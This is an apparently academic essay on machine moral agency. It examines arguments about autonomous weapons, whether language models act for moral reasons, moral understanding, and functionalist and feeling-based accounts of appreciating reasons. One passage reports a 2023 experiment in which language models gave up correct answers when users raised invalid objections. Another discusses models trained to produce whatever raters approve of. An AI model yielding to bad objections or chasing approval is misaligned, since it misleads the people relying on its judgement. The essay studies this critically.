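The second premise draws on Dancy and on John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however subtle, would sometimes give answers that strike us as wrong. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) challenges the first premise on the grounds that programmers can let a machine learn from sample cases without giving it moral principles, and might one day emulate a human brain. Guarini's network shows that such learning is possible on a small scale. A defender of the first premise could reply that the network's equations are a code. But then a brain that works by physical laws might be codifiable in the same sense, which would make the second premise much harder to defend.

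Their second argument allows that a machine's moral decisions might be as good as a person's. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. There is a strong moral objection to deploying something that makes decisions about life and death but can't make them for the right reasons.
2. Autonomous weapons can't act for reasons, so they can't act for the right ones.
3. So there is a strong moral objection to deploying autonomous weapons.

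Purves and colleagues support the first premise by imagining two soldiers, a racist who kills out of hatred and a sociopath who doesn't appreciate moral reasons at all. Even if both killed only legitimate targets, we would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. They support the second premise by arguing that taking something as a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act, and that machines have no such attitudes.

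The racist is a poor comparison because a machine without attitudes has no hatred. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. The sociopath is more like the machine, but some of our unease about him may come from suspecting that he will misbehave when nobody is watching, so we need to imagine that he is completely reliable. Many people might still feel uneasy, though perhaps less so.

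The blog post also compares a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement, but he is slow and misidentifies people, so he chooses a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. The machine does so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would choose 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the additional 150 to their families by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection, so their conclusion is compatible with sometimes deploying such a machine. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) rejects their argument as unsound.

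### Do language models act for moral reasons?

Semler (2025) argues in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, that existing language models don't act for moral reasons. She compares them to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't what makes it right to keep quiet.

She thinks ChatGPT is always in the man's position. In one stage of its training, people ranked possible answers, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. ChatGPT then learned to produce answers that the second model scored highly. If the raters had preferred sexist answers, ChatGPT would have learned to give them.

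Semler also considers the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that some machines act for reasons in a minimal sense, even without desires. These machines learn the likely results of each action and look several steps ahead. For example, a delivery robot might avoid a corridor because it predicts a locked door at the end. Given the robot's goal, the door counts against taking the corridor. Semler suggests that ChatGPT may qualify because of how it was trained, but this is doubtful, because the second model used in that training predicts how people will rate an answer, not what will happen next. Her main argument doesn't depend on this suggestion, because she thinks any reasons ChatGPT acts for concern people's preferences, not morality.

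Different raters would have produced different answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model only predicts approval. A child whose parents praised cruelty might have grown up cruel, but it doesn't follow that a kind child is only after praise. Natural selection favoured parental love because it helped genes to spread, yet parents don't comfort their children in order to spread their genes. Training on ratings might likewise produce a model that predicts approval, or one that responds to what is insulting about a sexist joke. Researchers could test for the difference in cases where the two models would give different answers, such as a sexist joke that the model has been told its raters love.

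Semler does distinguish children from language models. Children learn to reflect critically on moral principles as they develop, and she doubts that models trained to recognise patterns and please raters can acquire this ability. If she is right, whether a learner can later correct what it learned matters more than where its first dispositions came from.

### Revising a verdict

Suppose the nurse thinks she may tell the daughter because the patient agreed yesterday, and then learns that he was delirious at the time. If his agreement was her only reason, she should reconsider. She shouldn't reconsider merely because a colleague keeps saying she is wrong.

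Language models have had trouble distinguishing good objections from bad ones. Semler cites a 2023 experiment by Wang, Yue and Sun in which models answered difficult questions correctly but often gave up their answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. A good test therefore has to include both kinds of objection. For example, one model might change its verdict after 90 per cent of good objections and 85 per cent of bad ones, while another might do so after 60 per cent of good ones and 10 per cent of bad ones. The second model would be much better at recognising when to revise its verdict, even though it would do so less often.

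People wouldn't get perfect scores either. Haidt's dumbfounded participants kept their verdicts after they had run out of reasons for them. Semler anticipates the objection that she holds machines to a higher standard than people, and replies that people can respond to moral reasons but sometimes don't, whereas current machines can't. The distinction is fair, but we can tell a poorly used capacity from a missing one only by how well a person or machine does across many situations. The answer for machines could therefore change with the next model.

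This requirement is more useful for real machines than for the imaginary one in the hospital. A perfect table could include an entry for every possible conversation, with a change of verdict wherever the nurse made a good objection. A real machine can't store every conversation, so if it revised its verdicts correctly in a wide range of new conversations, we would have good reason to think it was using something more general than stored answers.

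### Understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills explains moral understanding as a set of abilities. Let *p* be the verdict that the nurse may not tell the daughter, and let *q* be the reason, that the patient asked for privacy. Someone who understands why *p* is true can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. infer *p* from *q*;
4. infer a similar verdict *p*′ from a similar reason *q*′;
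5. give *q* as the explanation when told *p*;
6. give *q*′ as the explanation when told *p*′.

A machine that returns perfect verdicts and nothing else can match the results of the third and fourth abilities, but it can't give the explanations that the others require. Those explanations matter to the nurse too. If she keeps quiet only because she trusts the machine's verdict, and not because the patient asked her to, she does the right thing without understanding any better what she owes him.

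Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses understanding with the ability to put it into words. For Sliwa, moral understanding is knowledge of right and wrong, so people who judge well but explain badly can still have it. Huck remains a problem for her account because he believes that helping Jim is wrong, and so doesn't seem to know that it is right. On either account, someone can deserve credit for responding to a moral reason without understanding why his act is right.

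Semler concludes that language models lack understanding on both accounts, but much of her evidence about their reasoning comes from tasks such as multiplication and chess. The latest model she discusses is OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. Zhu and Lazar have since found that newer models can list most of the considerations philosophers think matter in a moral case. This doesn't show that the models have all six abilities, but it means Semler's evidence can't settle the matter for current models.

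Semler also discusses a 2023 study in which GPT-4 took the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to resolve dilemmas and rate how important different considerations are. The researchers placed its moral reasoning at the level of graduate students. Semler suspects that GPT-4 had learned from examples of such reasoning in its training text. She also points out that listing a consideration isn't the same as being guided by it.

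*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* raises another doubt. Across more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas, the models' stage of moral reasoning varied so little between dilemmas that the researchers considered it abnormal by human standards. They also base their charge of moral ventriloquism on the models' lack of human moral development, but it isn't clear why that lack should matter in itself. Parthemore and Whitby, whose conditions for moral agency are otherwise very strict, accept that a moral agent could in principle have a highly unusual history. If someone woke from a coma with a complete moral education she had never been through, we would still test her understanding by talking to her.

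### Moral competence as learned dispositions

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. In the same way, anything that switches the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it warms up is a thermostat, whatever its parts are. If functionalism is true of moral competence, a machine could be morally competent without having a human brain.

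In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean defend a version they call "moral dispositional functionalism". Their proposed agent learns moral patterns from data about human behaviour, using neural networks and evolutionary computation, which varies candidate programs and keeps the best performers. The agent is meant to develop dispositions, as a person develops virtues through experience, rather than follow moral rules. Howard and Muntean connect this with particularism and apply their model to an example derived from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, whose passengers can't safely take in everyone in the water.

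If moral judgement is a learned disposition, nobody needs to be able to write it down as a list of principles in order to build it. Howard and Muntean can therefore answer the first argument of Purves and colleagues. They could answer the second by saying that taking something as a reason is also a matter of dispositions. On this view, a machine takes the patient's request as a reason if the request reliably inclines it to keep quiet, a strong enough competing reason can override this inclination, and the inclination disappears when the request turns out to be forged.

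A functionalist can deny that the hospital's table reasons, because she can require a machine to have internal states that do different jobs, such as one that registers the request and another that weighs it against the daughter's needs. A table that goes straight from a description to a verdict has no such states. But she still has to say which dispositions are moral, and learning them from human behaviour alone won't settle this, because people have vices as well as virtues.

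### Appreciating a reason without saying so

Coetsee thinks dispositions leave something out. In her example, Juliet asks her cousin Tybalt to stop punching Benvolio, whose family is feuding with theirs. When Tybalt asks whether she cares about the family's honour, she can say only that she is too soft to watch people suffer. Juliet responds to Benvolio's pain as a moral reason, although she doesn't describe it as one.

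Juliet has another cousin, Silas, who also tries to stop Tybalt but is indifferent to morality. Coetsee changes Silas's motives to test different accounts of what Juliet is doing:

| What appreciating a moral reason consists in | Why it fails, according to Coetsee |
|---|---|
| Caring for its own sake about something that is in fact a moral reason | Silas has a fixation on stopping pain, as someone might have on popping purple balloons |
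| Drawing inferences about the reason and being able to articulate them | Juliet and Huck can't do this |
| Having a mental state that reliably tracks moral reasons | By an accident of evolution, Silas has the same strange reaction to pain, theft and murder |
| Having a mental state that does what such states usually do | Other people's pain makes Silas feel itchy, and he stops the pain to relieve the itch |

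Coetsee proposes that Juliet feels Benvolio's pain as directing her, with a certain authority, to help him. Similarly, a talented young jazz pianist may feel that one chord should follow another without knowing any theory of harmony. Coetsee claims that moral appreciation requires this kind of feeling, at least in the central cases.

The itchy Silas is a weak counterexample to functionalism. If someone offered him a pill that stopped the itch, he would presumably take it and leave Benvolio to Tybalt. Juliet might take a pill to calm herself, but she would still think Benvolio needed help. Silas and Juliet therefore have different dispositions, and a functionalist can explain why only Juliet appreciates the reason.

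In Coetsee's stronger version, Silas has all of Juliet's dispositions from birth and differs only in his feelings. Where she feels indignation, for instance, he feels that something is weird or unseemly. This Silas would refuse to let the pill replace helping Benvolio, would run the same risks for him, and would give the same answers to Tybalt. Coetsee thinks Silas clearly doesn't appreciate moral reasons. A functionalist can reply that he does appreciate them but has unusual feelings about them. The argument depends on which description seems right, and no further fact about Silas's behaviour could settle that.

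Quick human judgement can meet Coetsee's requirement, because she doesn't say that the feeling has to occur every time. A nurse who once felt the force of a patient's request can respond to the next request without feeling it again. A machine that has never felt anything doesn't meet the requirement, so it can exclude machines without excluding people who judge quickly and can't explain themselves.

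Other requirements don't do this. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes acts that occur because they are reasonable from acts that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. In the first kind, the agent cares only about the outcome and needn't be aware of having reasons. If moral reasoning requires this awareness, a machine without it isn't reasoning morally, but neither is a person who pulls a child out of the road before thinking. The requirement that an agent be able to state his reasons excludes Huck most clearly, and a language model may meet it more easily than he does.

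We can give Huck credit for his response without calling it reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that attending to the facts is often enough when we can simply see that someone needs help. A medical researcher is less likely to just see what to do if caring for one sick person would slow down research that might help many others later. She needs to think about how the two considerations bear on each other. So a quick response can be a response to reasons without being reasoning, and the same could be true of a machine's.

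### Caring and being accountable

Some philosophers think moral judgement requires more than getting the reasons right. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place where thought becomes practical. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions.

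But people can reason well about things they don't care about. Someone with severe depression may correctly conclude that she ought to visit her sick brother, yet feel no inclination to go. Her lack of inclination is a problem, but her reasoning is sound. If we say a machine isn't reasoning because it doesn't care about the answer, we should say the same of her. We could instead require that a reasoner have cared at some time, which would include her and exclude the machine, but then we would have to explain how her earlier caring makes her present thinking count as reasoning.

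Being able to reason morally is also different from being accountable. A ten-year-old can work out that she should own up to breaking a window so that her brother doesn't get the blame, but we wouldn't hold her responsible as we would an adult. Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to be alive, to have a body and a place in a moral community, to be aware of itself, and to communicate its agency to others. These are conditions for holding someone responsible, and it would take a further argument to show that they are all necessary for reasoning about a promise.

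The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. That would let people correct them, but a robot could respond to blame without deserving it, just as a dog may change its behaviour when scolded. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that language models may assist human decisions but denies that they bear moral judgement or responsibility. Someone could agree that models bear no responsibility and still think that one had reasoned well about the nurse's case.

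Semler argues that handing a moral decision to a machine that isn't a moral agent replaces what should be an action with mere behaviour. Her objection would apply even if the hospital's machine were perfectly accurate. If the machine refuses the daughter's request automatically, nobody has decided to refuse her, so she can't ask anyone to justify the decision. This is a good argument for keeping a nurse involved, but it is harder to accept if involving one would lead to many more wrong decisions.

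### What a test could settle

Only some of these requirements are ones that researchers could test by giving a machine new cases and objections.

| Requirement | Can we test it from outside? | Does quick human judgement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes with the relevant facts and not with irrelevant ones | Yes | Often |
| Good objections change the verdict and bad ones don't | Yes | Sometimes |
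| The reasoner can explain the verdict and apply the explanation to similar cases | Yes | Often not |
| The reasoner believes that something counts in favour of the act | Only if we agree on what a belief is | Disputed |
| The reasoner has felt the force of moral reasons | No | Yes, according to Coetsee |

Howard and Muntean's functionalism involves only the first three kinds of requirement, though a functionalist may also want to look inside the machine to rule out a lookup table. The second argument of Purves and colleagues depends on the fourth kind, because they deny that machines have the attitudes needed to treat something as a reason. Better scores on moral tests wouldn't answer this argument unless Purves and colleagues also changed their view of what those attitudes are.

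Semler's view spans more than one row. She argues that a moral agent doesn't need consciousness and that a future machine could be one, so she could accept that a machine without the feeling Coetsee requires reasons morally. But she also thinks existing systems have no mental states, and passing the first three tests wouldn't by itself change her mind. She and Coetsee could therefore agree that no current language model appreciates moral reasons, yet disagree about a machine that had beliefs and intentions but felt nothing.
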